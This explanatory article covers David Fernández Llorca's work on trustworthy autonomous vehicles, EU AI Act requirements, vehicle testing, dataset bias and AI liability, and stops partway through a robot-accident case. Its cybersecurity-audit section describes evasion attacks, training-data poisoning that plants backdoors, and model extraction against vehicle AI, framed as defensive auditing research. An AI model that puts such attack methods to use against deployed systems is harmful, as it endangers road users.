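# David Fernández Llorca on trustworthy autonomous vehicles and the requirements and standards of the EU AI Act

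## From computer vision for cars to the 2021 report on trustworthy autonomous vehicles

David Fernández Llorca is a computer-vision researcher who works on self-driving vehicles and the European rules for the artificial intelligence (AI) in them. Fernández Llorca is a full professor at the University of Alcalá, near Madrid, and a scientific officer at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, which advises on policy but does not set it. The earlier engineering work is about how a car can recognise people and other vehicles from sensor data and predict what they will do next. The later work, nearly all co-authored, is about the conditions under which such a system deserves trust, first in vehicles and then under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

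Fernández Llorca used to lead INVETT, the Alcalá research group on intelligent vehicles. The group's profile, *David Fernández-Llorca*, lists a master's in telecommunications engineering in 2003 and a doctorate in 2008, both from Alcalá. Fernández Llorca also spent time in 2008 in the environment perception group at Daimler's research department in Ulm, and in 2009 co-founded a company that inspects road infrastructure with computer vision. A 2019 stay in John Tsotsos's vision laboratory at York University in Toronto led to a joint paper on recognising from video when a neighbouring car is about to change lane. Fernández Llorca had moved to the JRC by 2021, since *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021) gives the centre's Seville address. The co-author, Emilia Gómez, also works there. Fernández Llorca remains a professor at Alcalá.

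Pedestrian detection shows why errors in this field matter. A detector is a program, trained on many labelled images, that estimates the probability that a person is in each part of a new image. Engineers choose a threshold, the probability above which the car reacts. At a low threshold, the detector finds nearly everyone but raises many false alarms. Engineers measure its errors with recall, the share of real pedestrians found, TP/(TP + FN), and precision, the share of alarms that are real, TP/(TP + FP), where TP counts correct detections, FN missed people and FP false alarms. Raising the threshold tends to increase precision but lower recall. A missed pedestrian may mean a collision, while a false alarm means an emergency stop that the driver behind does not expect. Fernández Llorca and Gómez conclude that the choice of threshold is technical but "also a policy decision", since somebody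 has to weigh avoidable collisions against needless braking.

To plan a path, a car must estimate where a person will be in a few seconds as well as where that person is now. It must base this estimate on the person's position, speed, body posture and gaze, the street layout and the behaviour of people nearby. Researchers score such forecasts by displacement error, the distance between the predicted and actual positions, either averaged along the path or measured at its end. If the forecast is wrong, a car can follow its plan perfectly and still drive into the space that a cyclist is about to occupy. Fernández Llorca continued to work on this problem after joining the JRC. Universidad de Alcalá's *David Fernández Llorca* lists a 2024 article on making motion prediction trustworthy.

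### The checklist, the levels and type approval

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight; robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. A year later the group turned them into ALTAI, an assessment list that developers can use to examine their own systems. Nothing in it was specific to cars. Fernández Llorca and Gómez adapted it for autonomous vehicles, in what they believed was the first attempt to apply the seven requirements to them. Their version has 70 coded criteria, of which 22 fall under robustness and safety and only five under transparency.

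They also had to settle what counts as an autonomous vehicle. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Strictly, a level describes a driving function within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed it), so one car can have functions at several levels. The authors criticize the scale, especially Level 5, which assumes a function that works under all conditions; they think there will always be some limit. They still use the scale, but add three plainer words based on what the person in the car has to do.

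| SAE level | The authors' term | Person's role | Responsibility for driving | Technology readiness in 2021 (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Driver | Full | 9 |
| 1–2 | Assisted | Assisted driver | Full | 9 |
| 3 | Automated | Backup driver | Shared | 5–9 |
| 4 | Autonomous | Passenger | None | 4–7 |
| 5 | Autonomous | Passenger | None | 1–4 |

The readiness scores rate maturity from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use). The range at Level 3 is wide because the scores depend heavily on the function, and keeping a lane on a motorway is a far narrower task than driving a taxi through a city.

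Type approval is the check that a vehicle model meets the rules before a manufacturer may sell it. For years the EU allowed new automation through exemptions, each based on one country's safety assessment. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 introduced the first EU definitions of automated and fully automated vehicles and required the Commission to write the technical specifications. Those specifications were still unwritten when Fernández Llorca and Gómez finished their report, and they wrote it with the chance to influence them in mind.

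### How the authors assessed a vehicle

They began by splitting automated driving into five operational layers. Localisation places the car on a detailed map, to within a few centimetres. Scene understanding finds the people and vehicles around it and predicts their movements. Path planning picks a trajectory and a speed, control turns these into steering and braking, and user interaction covers every exchange with people inside and outside the car. All five layers rely heavily on AI.

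*Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* assesses the vehicle as a whole, though it acknowledges that examining each layer separately would do more justice to problems as different as reading a map and talking to a passenger. Its reasons for this choice are not quite consistent. The chapter on method calls the whole-vehicle approach less comprehensive "and therefore more feasible", while the conclusions call holistic approaches the most appropriate but also the most complex to implement, and suggest that working on one requirement at a time may be a better first step. Perhaps the two statements concern different tasks. Reviewing the literature once for the whole vehicle is easier than reviewing it separately for each of five layers, but an authority would find it very hard to test a whole vehicle against 70 criteria.

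For each requirement, they then considered both the people inside the vehicle and the external road users. Depending on the level of automation, a person inside may be a driver, a backup driver or a passenger. External road users include pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who never chose to deal with the autonomous vehicle. The interests of the two groups can conflict. For example, pedestrians who know that the car will always stop can step into the road whenever they like, which delays the passengers.

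The authors weighed each criterion's maturity, relevance and time horizon and gave it one of three ratings: critical in the short term, important in the medium term, or having an impact in the long term. The ratings were the two authors' own judgement, based on their reading of the research rather than a survey or formula. They considered robustness and safety probably the most relevant requirement, and general safety the factor that matters most for whether people adopt the technology. They found it very hard to foresee any effect of these vehicles on democratic processes, and regarded criteria such as an ethics review board as too generic to have any special meaning for cars. Maturity also varied widely. Interfaces for people inside the car were a well-known research topic, but interfaces for people outside it were much less so. Methods for testing what a car does after a failure were at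 a very early stage, and research on design for passengers with disabilities had produced only conceptual models.

### The findings, requirement by requirement

On human agency, the authors report that people's sense of control falls as automation rises, which can lead some to refuse the technology and others to rely on it too much. They worry most about Level 3, which they call "a perhaps necessary, but not desirable, transitional step". The backup driver may in theory turn to other tasks, but in practice has to pay attention almost permanently to respond in time to any failure.

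The authors also consider how safe autonomous vehicles should be. In the studies they review, the public wants anything from a 75 per cent improvement on the average driver to a hundredfold one. The authors suspect these answers are biased, since most people think they drive better than average and distrust algorithms. They ask whether a car only slightly safer than the average driver might be acceptable, and cite an estimate that even a 10 per cent gain could save hundreds of thousands of lives. The argument is sound for a whole population but weaker for the individual. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver who switched to a car 10 per cent better than that average could end up less safe. The authors also say that an AI component must not keep training itself while the car is in operation, and that any substantial update may require new tests.

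Transparency is difficult partly because there is so much to trace and record. Engineers must be able to trace a fault back through the parts, requirements and tests behind it. The control units of a conventional car involve about 100,000 such items, and those of an autonomous car might involve 10 million. The sensors alone produce between 1.4 and 19 terabytes of data an hour. No car can store all of that, so *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* calls for selective recording of important moments, such as encounters with other road users. It also calls for explanations suited to each audience, including passengers who want to know why the car braked and approval authorities that want to know whether it will brake next time.

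Fernández Llorca and Gómez reject a much-discussed line of research on fairness that includes the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected some 40 million answers on whom a car should spare when a crash is unavoidable. They argue that such emergencies are extremely rare, and that a car acting on the answers would have to estimate people's social worth, which is discrimination. They call for the same level of safety for everyone, which may require the car to treat people differently. For example, it should slow down more for a child at the kerb than for an adult, because the child is more likely to run out. They accept extra caution where behaviour is harder to predict, but are wary of giving people extra protection simply because they are more vulnerable, since this might look like placing a higher value on their lives. They also warn that detectors may work worse for some groups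 of pedestrians than for others.

They do not predict a net effect on the environment. Smoother driving could cut fuel use by up to 20 per cent, and vehicles travelling in close convoy could save 10 to 25 per cent. According to most studies, however, cars would cover more kilometres in total, because new groups of people could use them and some would drive around empty. They expect no job losses up to Level 3, since a driver stays on board. Above that level they consider job losses probable, but limited by the fact that drivers also load vehicles, do paperwork and perform other non-driving tasks.

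The 2021 report argues that accountability requires independent outside auditors, who would need deep access to systems that manufacturers regard as trade secrets. Because few people had the expertise at the time, it predicts that early audits will be mostly internal. It adds that moving the burden of proof to the manufacturer would help victims.

### Privacy against prediction

The authors warn that the requirements can conflict with each other. Their most developed example concerns cameras. To learn how pedestrians behave, a developer needs a vast number of street images, and EU data protection law applies to these because they are full of faces and number plates. Passengers can agree to the recording before a trip, but nobody can ask every passer-by. In 2021 the authors thought that people outside the car could consent only by indirect means, such as markings that identify the vehicle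 and a public website. In *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a Joint Research Centre policy brief that they prepared, they call this consent impossible or disproportionately difficult to obtain.

If the car processes images on the spot and discards them, the intrusion on privacy is small. But developers want to keep data to improve the system and to find out why it failed. They also cannot easily promise to collect only what they need, because nobody yet knows how much that is.

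The usual remedy is to blur faces and number plates, as Google does in Street View. This barely affects localisation, since the car finds its position from buildings and other fixed objects, and a developer could even erase the pedestrians altogether. But blurring removes information that a system needs to learn to predict what pedestrians will do. Whether someone is about to step off the kerb shows partly in their gaze and posture, and blurring the head hides where they are looking. A detector trained on altered images may also learn to recognise the blur, which will not be present on the road.

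The proposed solution is de-identification. A generative model replaces a face, rather than hiding it, with a realistic artificial one that keeps the features useful for prediction, including age, sex, skin tone, expression and the direction of the head and eyes. A number plate gets a random number in the same format. If the result is truly anonymous, data protection law no longer applies and the training data stays useful.

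The more features the artificial face preserves, the more it reveals about the real person, and clothes, place and time of day may identify someone even after the face is replaced. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite several methods but give no measurements of how much prediction accuracy survives, or of how often a person could still be recognised. The proposal is therefore a reasonable research direction but not yet a solution. It also conflicts with another interpretation of fairness. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, a study of driver-assistance software, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) count the masking of attributes such as gender and ethnicity as an advantage of anonymising faces. Fernández Llorca and Gómez want to keep those attributes, because a car can hardly adapt to a child it cannot tell from an adult.

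### What the authors asked for, and who took it up

The 2021 report mainly recommends that future EU type approval for autonomous vehicles should include elements of the AI Act, then still a proposal, and of the seven requirements behind it. Its findings also lead to narrower recommendations, including a clear classification of operating conditions, a specification of the safe state that a car must reach after a failure, and explainability as a condition of approval. The report also recommends that safety tests cover oversight, transparency and fairness as well as collisions.

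The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is more assertive in its 2022 brief. The report had said that the AI Act "may be relevant" to rules for vehicles. In the brief, the JRC treats the Act as highly relevant, describes the AI in these vehicles as clearly serving as safety components, and expects later technical rules to be consistent with the Act. It also proposes a discussion among all the parties concerned to work out the requirements in detail. Neither document is binding, and the report carries the JRC's standard notice that its content "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission".

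In 2023 the two authors published "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Requirements in the Autonomous Driving Domain". Consorcio Madroño's catalogue of publications, *Fernández Llorca, David*, lists it as an eleven-page article in *Computer*, the magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. The article covers the same subject as the report and differs mainly in being much shorter and reaching a wider, professional readership.

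Other researchers have used the framework. The EU project AI4CCAM develops models that anticipate how pedestrians and cyclists will behave in city traffic, according to BSC, the supercomputing centre in Barcelona. Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* (2023), where CCAM stands for connected, cooperative and automated mobility, lists the 2021 report among the guidelines on which the project based its method. The project planned to try the method first on a driver-assistance system that predicts trajectories. In *A Methodology to Enhance Transparency for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Cañas and Nieto used the JRC criteria to design a model card, a short standard document that describes an AI system to the people who rely on it. Both cases show researchers using the criteria to organise and document their own work, not an authority using them to approve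 or refuse a car.

Borg and colleagues had criticized the general assessment list before the report came out, in a study the report does not cite. Acting as a fictional supplier, they applied the list to SMIRK, a prototype that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Most of the questions applied, but those about social interaction did not, because a driver interacts with the car rather than with one braking system inside it. Accessibility was the carmaker's responsibility, and the questions on society and the environment were too broad for a supplier to answer. Much of the accountability section repeated earlier sections. They asked for separate versions of the list for different industries and stages of development.

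The 2021 report partly meets the first of these wishes, but it keeps some of the repetition, with a criterion about mistaking a machine for a human appearing under both agency and robustness. Treating the vehicle as a whole also makes the discarded questions relevant again, since a carmaker can answer for the interface and the emissions. This is less useful to a firm that supplies a single component, whose answers may differ from the carmaker's. Borg and colleagues judged false alarms the main hazard for SMIRK because a human driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody on board has that task, so missing a pedestrian becomes a much more serious error than a false alarm.

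The two pairs of conclusions differ most on how much the list adds to existing practice. Borg and colleagues thought that proper safety and security certification would be enough to satisfy it, whereas Fernández Llorca and Gómez want type approval to go well beyond safety and robustness. Some of the difference arises because Borg and colleagues studied SMIRK, a braking aid for a car with a driver, while Fernández Llorca and Gómez considered driverless cars. The SMIRK study was also a paper exercise with a fictional company. Even so, the three-step ratings do not show which of the 70 criteria would change an approval decision for a carmaker that already holds its safety certificates.

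## How to test vehicles that depend on AI, 2022 to 2026

The 2021 report recommended that approval authorities test for more than collisions, but did not specify how. The JRC addressed that question at an online workshop on 29 and 30 March 2022, with 14 talks and 36 participants. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) summarises the talks and names 21 people: 15 invited speakers and six organisers from the JRC, including Fernández Llorca. Later papers call them "21 expert academics", which is not quite accurate because the speakers included staff of the parts supplier Valeo, Germany's cybersecurity agency and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

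Six of the speakers joined the organisers to write a longer analysis. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) released it as a preprint, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, and Fernández Llorca (2025) and eleven co-authors published the revised version in *European Transport Research Review*. The preprint analyses the AI Act as proposed in 2021, while the article uses the law that entered into force in August 2024. The article also adds a review of related work and a section on the study's limits, in which the authors acknowledge that they relied on expert opinion, collected no data of their own and left out human oversight, privacy and accountability. They did not try their proposed tests on a vehicle.

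### How the AI Act reaches cars

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which cover matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and robustness, do not apply directly to cars. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as toys and lifts. Section B contains the two main laws on vehicle approval, Regulations (EU) 2018/858 and 2019/2144, and Article 2(2) exempts products under that section from nearly all of the Act. The main provision that still applies requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules under the vehicle laws for AI systems that are safety components.

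Fernández Llorca and co-authors describe this duty more strongly in a sentence that the preprint lacks, saying that the later rules must "incorporate" the requirements. The difference matters because if the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, it can soften them where they suit vehicles badly. Until the Commission writes such rules, the Act itself does not oblige carmakers to show that their perception software meets the high-risk requirements.

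An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 appears to leave this route in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, lists changes to the AI Act, the aviation safety regulation and the Machinery Regulation, but to neither vehicle law. The amendment also postpones the requirements for AI inside products to August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, that date applies to Section A. The amendment therefore sets no deadline for cars.

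### What counts as a safety component

The instruction to the Commission covers only safety components, so its scope depends on how that term is defined. The 2024 Act defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 adds the condition that the product must be able to run without the part, or with a normal part in its place. An emergency stop on a saw is a clear example, since the saw cuts just as well without it. EU law on lifts lists similar parts, such as devices that limit a lift's speed.

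Fernández Llorca and co-authors argue that this condition does not suit autonomous vehicles. Perception and planning look like safety components because someone may die if either fails, but the car cannot drive without them. The parts it can do without, such as the infotainment system, have little to do with safety. If regulators applied the machinery condition literally, they would exclude nearly all the AI that could cause a crash.

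The argument is strongest for Levels 4 and 5. The paper also counts vehicle warnings among the parts that are not relevant to safety, which is hard to accept for a car with a driver. A collision warning or an automatic brake like SMIRK exists only for safety, and the car runs without it. The machinery condition would cover the automatic brake in an ordinary car but miss the entire perception system of a driverless one. The Act's own definition avoids this result because it contains no such condition, but there is a risk that regulators will read it in the light of the older laws.

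The authors point out that an average car has more than 30,000 parts. They want a clear definition of which AI systems count as safety components, and in which contexts, but do not propose one themselves. This is more cautious than the JRC's 2022 brief, which described the AI in these vehicles as clearly serving as safety components.

### Why a track test is not enough

A conventional approval test consists of a few fixed situations with a pass mark for each. On the track, a robot can steer the car while instruments measure its position to within about a centimetre. A dummy pedestrian crosses on a low platform that the car can safely drive over. Testers can repeat the test exactly, but manufacturers know the dummy and its route in advance. They could tune a detector to that dummy without making it better at recognising people in different clothes.

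Small changes in the scene can alter the task. Patrick Seiniger, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, showed the workshop a test at the JRC in which the dummy could approach from the right, across plain asphalt, or from the left, out of grass that hid part of its legs. He asked why testers should not randomise such details on the spot.

Philip Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point about the safe distance to the car ahead. On a level road, the shortest braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With the friction values on Koopman's slides, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 13 metres on dry concrete (μ = 0.75) and between 65 and 100 metres on ice (μ = 0.15 to 0.1). Worn brakes, tyre pressure and the slope of the road also change the distance. A test on a dry track covers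 one point in this range. Testers also need more than a collection of situations that human drivers find difficult, since an AI system may fail in quite different ones.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which supplied the specifications for fully automated vehicles that were still missing in 2021, takes a broader approach. It sets requirements for a range of operating conditions and does not limit the possible test cases. Seiniger pointed out that the testing body could therefore choose easy cases. To counter this, market surveillance authorities retest cars already on sale, and a car that passed an easy test may then fail a harder one.

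### What authorities can learn after approval

The 2022 regulation also introduced in-service monitoring and reporting. Data from vehicles in use show whether the driving system remains safe on the road and reveal risks that nobody thought to test for. Fernández Llorca and co-authors consider this well aligned with the AI Act's post-market monitoring, under which providers collect experience with their systems and correct faults. Both kinds of monitoring depend heavily on what the company chooses to record and what it recognises as a problem.

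Crash investigators start from a single failure, collect the facts, establish the order of events and only then look for causes, which usually involve a mixture of people, machine and surroundings. The paper recommends learning from aviation, which has investigated accidents with autopilots for decades. It attributes the loss of an Air France aircraft in 2009 to a problem with the human interface, and the crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali in 1995 to poor human supervision. Investigations can also find problems that would not appear in a vehicle's sensor data. Ensar Becic of the NTSB told the workshop that the board's inquiries had identified weak regulatory oversight and shortcomings in a developer's safety culture.

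Investigators can work only with the data that the car keeps. The article describes two recorders discussed at the UN. One saves crash data when triggered by an event such as an airbag deploying. The other is always on and logs interactions between the driver and the system. According to the article, these may not be enough for collisions and near misses with pedestrians or cyclists. A car can hit a pedestrian without setting off an airbag, and a log of who was driving does not show how the system misclassified the pedestrian. Investigators may also need the manufacturer's help to read the data.

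### Cybersecurity audits

An attacker can interfere with a car's AI in several ways. Evasion attacks alter what the sensors receive so that the system misreads it. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that only a trigger activates. Other attacks extract private training data or copy the model. Because much of the research is theoretical, Fernández Llorca and co-authors propose four levels of concreteness to show how close a threat is to real-world driving.

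| Level | Evidence for the weakness |
|---|---|
| I | Researchers found it in a type of AI that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection |
| II | Researchers found it on a driving task, such as reading traffic signs |
| III | Experiments confirmed it in a vehicle or on a similar testbed |
| IV | Someone reported it in a car on the road |

Most of the attacks the authors list are at level II. The incidents they place at or near level IV were probably ordinary failures with no attacker, and they know of no poisoning of a car's AI outside research. Yuval Elovici and Asaf Shabtai told the workshop that, in experiments, two commercial driver-assistance systems had reacted to projected images as if they were real objects. Their countermeasure had a detection rate of 99.4 per cent with no false alarms.

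In the proposed audit, the auditors examine the model's design, attack the model as part of the larger system and check whether its defences work. They need full access to the inside of the model, which a real attacker would probably lack, so that they can search directly for the most damaging inputs and estimate the worst case. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs may miss a weakness that becomes easy to exploit once someone leaks the model. Under the proposal, an independent third party would receive this access in confidence to protect trade secrets. The tests would also be kept secret, since developers could otherwise tune a model to pass them, as they could with the standard dummy.

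Auditors must also check their own attacks. As they allow larger changes to the input, the attacks should succeed more often, until the model does no better than guessing. If this does not happen, the attacks are probably faulty, and a good score is little evidence that the model is robust.

The largest gap is the lack of a realistic attacker to test against. Researchers do not agree on how much an attacker could alter a car's sensor input, so an audit has no obvious pass mark. They also have no conclusive way to detect backdoors. Most of the available tools are for images, and far fewer are for lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A car also contains many AI components, and one that passes its own audit may still cause problems when combined with the others. One proposal is to audit the parts first and then the assembled system. Another is to start with the whole system and examine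 the parts only if it fails.

### Explanations as evidence

A car that brakes for a dummy may have recognised a human shape or reacted to something peculiar to the test. Kriston and colleagues say the main use of explanations during testing is that they can help show that a car passed for the right reason.

The most concrete proposal in the 2025 article comes from commentary driving, in which drivers say aloud what they observe and intend to do. In a field study the article cites, researchers drove through a city, recorded an instructor's commentary and the sensor data, and used both to design software that explains a car's actions. The software also gives counterfactual explanations, which describe how the car would have acted in different circumstances. Human judges found the explanations of stopping and moving off more plausible than those of sideways movements.

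A plausible explanation can still be wrong. If the car misclassifies a new kind of road user, the explanation will rest on the same mistake. Many current methods highlight the parts of an image that a neural network weighted most heavily, but this does not establish what caused the decision. Because there is no standard way to evaluate explanations, the authors find it unclear how a regulator could set a minimum requirement.

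*Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2022), which Fernández Llorca co-wrote, describes a predictor with a more explainable structure than the model it was based on. The paper reports results similar to that model's, which suggests that in this case explainability did not reduce accuracy much.

### Tests of behaviour prediction

A car waiting at a junction cannot know whether an approaching vehicle will turn or go straight on, so a good predictor gives several possible paths. The usual benchmarks judge these by the best one. For K predicted paths, the score is the smallest average displacement error among them:

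minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σₜ ‖predicted positionₖ,ₜ − actual positionₜ‖

where k numbers the paths and t the T moments of the forecast. A model can thus score well with one accurate path and several that lead off the road. The car's planner does not know in advance which path is the accurate one.

*Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2023; journal issue 2024), with Fernández Llorca as last author, proposes a broader evaluation of motion prediction. It combines accuracy with diversity (whether the predicted paths represent different intentions) and admissibility (whether they stay on the road and follow traffic rules). The paper also adds a new measure of how many predicted paths run against oncoming traffic.

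They also tested how two leading predictors, PGP and DenseTNT, perform when perception fails. Before each forecast, they hid lanes or other road users at random, but still gave the predictors the past movement of the vehicle whose path they had to forecast. A forecast counts as a miss if no predicted path ends within two metres of the true endpoint.

| Hidden from the predictor | PGP: error of the best of five paths | DenseTNT: misses |
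|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.30 m | 4.3% |
| A fifth of other road users | 1.32 m | 4.4% |
| All other road users | 1.42 m | 5.7% |
| A fifth of the lanes | 1.54 m | 8.4% |

Hiding all other road users harmed predictions less than hiding a fifth of the lanes. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues interpret this mainly as a weakness of the benchmarks rather than as robustness. Most recorded scenes contain no interaction that greatly changes a vehicle's path, and about 91 per cent of the manoeuvres in the DenseTNT data were straight ahead. A good score on such data is weak evidence that a model can predict a cyclist swerving around an opening car door.

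The team then added a layer to DenseTNT that groups its 12 predicted endpoints into intentions, such as keeping to a lane or leaving it. This cut the share of predictions against oncoming traffic from about 7 per cent to zero, but only because the layer discards endpoints that do not fit the direction of a lane. It could also discard a correct prediction that someone will overtake on the wrong side of the road, which is when a warning would matter most. In a survey of 39 technical experts, 87 per cent found the grouped intentions easier to understand than the separate paths. The survey did not measure whether the grouping led to safer driving.

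Fernández Llorca and co-authors want testers to look for failures more actively. They suggest scoring each kind of interaction separately, so that a few failures are not lost among thousands of straight-line cases. Software can also alter recorded scenes realistically until a predictor fails, then search for real places that resemble the altered scenes. In one example, shifting a person's observed path by less than five centimetres led the predictor to forecast a collision. For physical tests, they recommend using more varied dummies, as well as simulators in which real people move in virtual reality. These methods do not guarantee that the tests include the interactions that matter, and researchers still lack a measure of the quality of a whole set of predictions.

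### Fairness towards road users

It is hard to test whether a detector works equally well for everyone if the test images have no labels describing the people in them. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) added such labels to six widely used datasets from Europe, the US and Asia. Five annotators labelled more than 90,000 people by age, sex, skin tone, means of transport and whether they were in a group. They also labelled more than 50,000 vehicles by type and colour. They practised together on a small set of images, and could answer "unknown" rather than guess.

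All five annotators labelled the same 5,400 people, so the researchers could measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For age, P was 94.7 per cent, but κ was only 0.42, because nearly everyone in the images is an adult and annotators who labelled at random in the same proportions would agree 91 per cent of the time. Kappa was 0.84 for means of transport, 0.62 for sex and 0.49 for skin tone, so the figures on skin tone deserve more caution.

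Children made up about 1 per cent of the people in the six datasets, ranging from 0.3 to 2.7 per cent. Wheelchair users made up less than 0.1 per cent of the people in each. Men outnumbered women in every dataset. Between 43 and 63 per cent of people were men and 26 to 34 per cent were women, with the rest mostly unknown. People with dark skin accounted for 12 and 18 per cent in the two datasets recorded at least partly in the US, but no more than about 3 per cent in the other four.

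These figures describe the datasets, not the performance of any detector. Earlier studies that the researchers cite found that some detectors performed worse for certain groups, and too few training examples are a likely cause. But children also appear smaller in an image, and detectors generally do worse with people who appear small, so more pictures of children might not close the gap. Small groups also make test results less precise. At the planned sample sizes, the percentages amount to only about 60 wheelchair users. If a detector missed six of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent.

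Fairness also concerns how the car acts after it detects someone. The 2025 article cites an expert group's view that deployment would be unethical if any one group of road users faced more risk, even if the total risk fell. Regulators would therefore need results for each group, not just an average crash rate. The article also discusses ethical goal functions, which score possible actions by priorities that lawmakers have agreed on in advance. A car could use one to decide, for example, whether to mount the pavement to avoid a collision. The article leaves open how society would agree on the priorities and how engineers would turn them into numbers. Kriston and colleagues had already found that fairness prompted fewer questions at the workshop than the other topics, and that there were not enough data to assess it.

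### The proposals and the rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). China, the EU, Britain, the US, Canada and Japan drafted the rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). They start in January 2027, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

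The new rules are consistent with the article's view that approval should not depend on a single test before sale. According to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), the manufacturer's duties include safety management, documentation, a framework for tests and validation, and safety after the vehicle enters service. The EU's 2022 regulation had already moved toward this approach with its open range of test cases and in-service monitoring.

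The overlap is smaller for the tests specific to AI. The Straits Times lists audited safety governance, but auditing how a company manages safety is different from attacking its model with full access to it. These accounts do not list explainability or equal detection rates for different road users among the main duties. An authority could examine both as part of validation, but a manufacturer could argue that the rules do not require them.

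The AI Act could fill part of this gap in Europe, because the Commission must consider the Act's requirements when it writes further vehicle rules. However, the EU prefers UN regulations because they let many countries apply the same requirements. The more the Commission adds from the AI Act, the further European approval will move from the common rules the EU has just helped to write.

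## Who must prove what when an AI system causes harm

If testing misses a fault and someone gets hurt, the injured person normally has to prove who is responsible. Fernández Llorca and Gómez had thought that moving this burden to the manufacturer would help victims, but doing so would require major changes to national and EU law. They also noted that a victim or insurer would need much the same information and expertise as an auditor. Fernández Llorca returned to the question with four JRC colleagues, Vicky Charisi, Ronan Hamon, Ignacio Sánchez and Emilia Gómez. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022, final version 2023) works through three imagined accidents to find out where an expert witness would get stuck.

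### Three kinds of liability

A victim who has no contract with the company responsible can claim under three kinds of liability, sometimes all at once. The car crash in the table is an example from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied a proposed law on AI liability.

| Liability | What the victim must prove | Whom the victim of a car crash could sue |
|---|---|---|
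| Fault-based | Someone acted carelessly or intentionally, and this caused the damage | The driver at fault |
| Strict | A risk for which the law holds someone responsible led to the damage | The vehicle's owner |
| Product | The product was defective, and the defect caused the damage | The manufacturer |

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, even if the manufacturer took every care. Strict liability is easiest for victims, who do not have to explain why the car crashed. But Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that an owner or operator who pays will probably try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and may then have to prove a defect or fault.

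### Four features that obstruct proof

The authors trace the difficulty to four features of machine learning. The first is a lack of causality, since these systems learn statistical patterns rather than causes. Their training usually assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. Real streets don't meet this assumption, so a vision system may fail to recognise a familiar object in new light or against a new background.

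Opacity means that even developers with access to the code, trained parameters and data may be unable to explain a decision. A model becomes unpredictable when its training data include few examples of a situation, or when it fits its examples so closely that it handles new ones badly. A barely visible change in the input can then change the output abruptly. In some models the output also depends on an internal state, so the same image can produce different results at different times.

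The fourth feature is self and continuous learning. A self-learning system finds patterns without supervision, and a continuously learning one keeps training while in use. If a product has changed since it was sold, a victim can hardly prove that it was defective when it left the manufacturer. But the authors give this feature less weight than the others because they expect regulators to forbid any learning that could later make a product dangerous, since safety approval covers one version of it. They cite a preliminary consensus on this in vehicle regulation.

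### How the authors chose their cases

Each case had to meet all the authors' conditions. The technology had to be at readiness level 5 to 7 on the nine-point scale, meaning developers had at least tried it in realistic surroundings, though it might not yet be on sale. The machine had to move around a non-private place without human control and be reasonably likely to injure bystanders or damage their property. The victim could not have a contract with the provider or user, and the damage had to fall under fault-based or product liability, with no insurance to cover it.

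The insurance condition excluded autonomous vehicles, because motor insurance would cover the damage they cause. This is reasonable for an injured pedestrian, since the insurer pays. But the problem of proof remains, because the insurer can then take the victim's place and sue the manufacturer, as noted in a footnote in the 2021 report.

The authors also assumed that the defendant cooperates and hands over documents, training data and logs, which is the best case for a victim. But they assumed that the victim sues the suppliers of the AI components, which requires the most technical proof.

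### The cleaning robot

A fleet of robots cleans a city's pedestrian streets. Each robot has cameras, lidar, radar and other sensors, with separate AI components for tasks such as finding litter, detecting obstacles and planning a path. An employee in a remote control centre chooses the areas to clean and monitors several robots at once.

A colourful pushchair stands in front of an advertising banner with similar colours while the baby's guardian looks into a shop window. A robot drives into the pushchair, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

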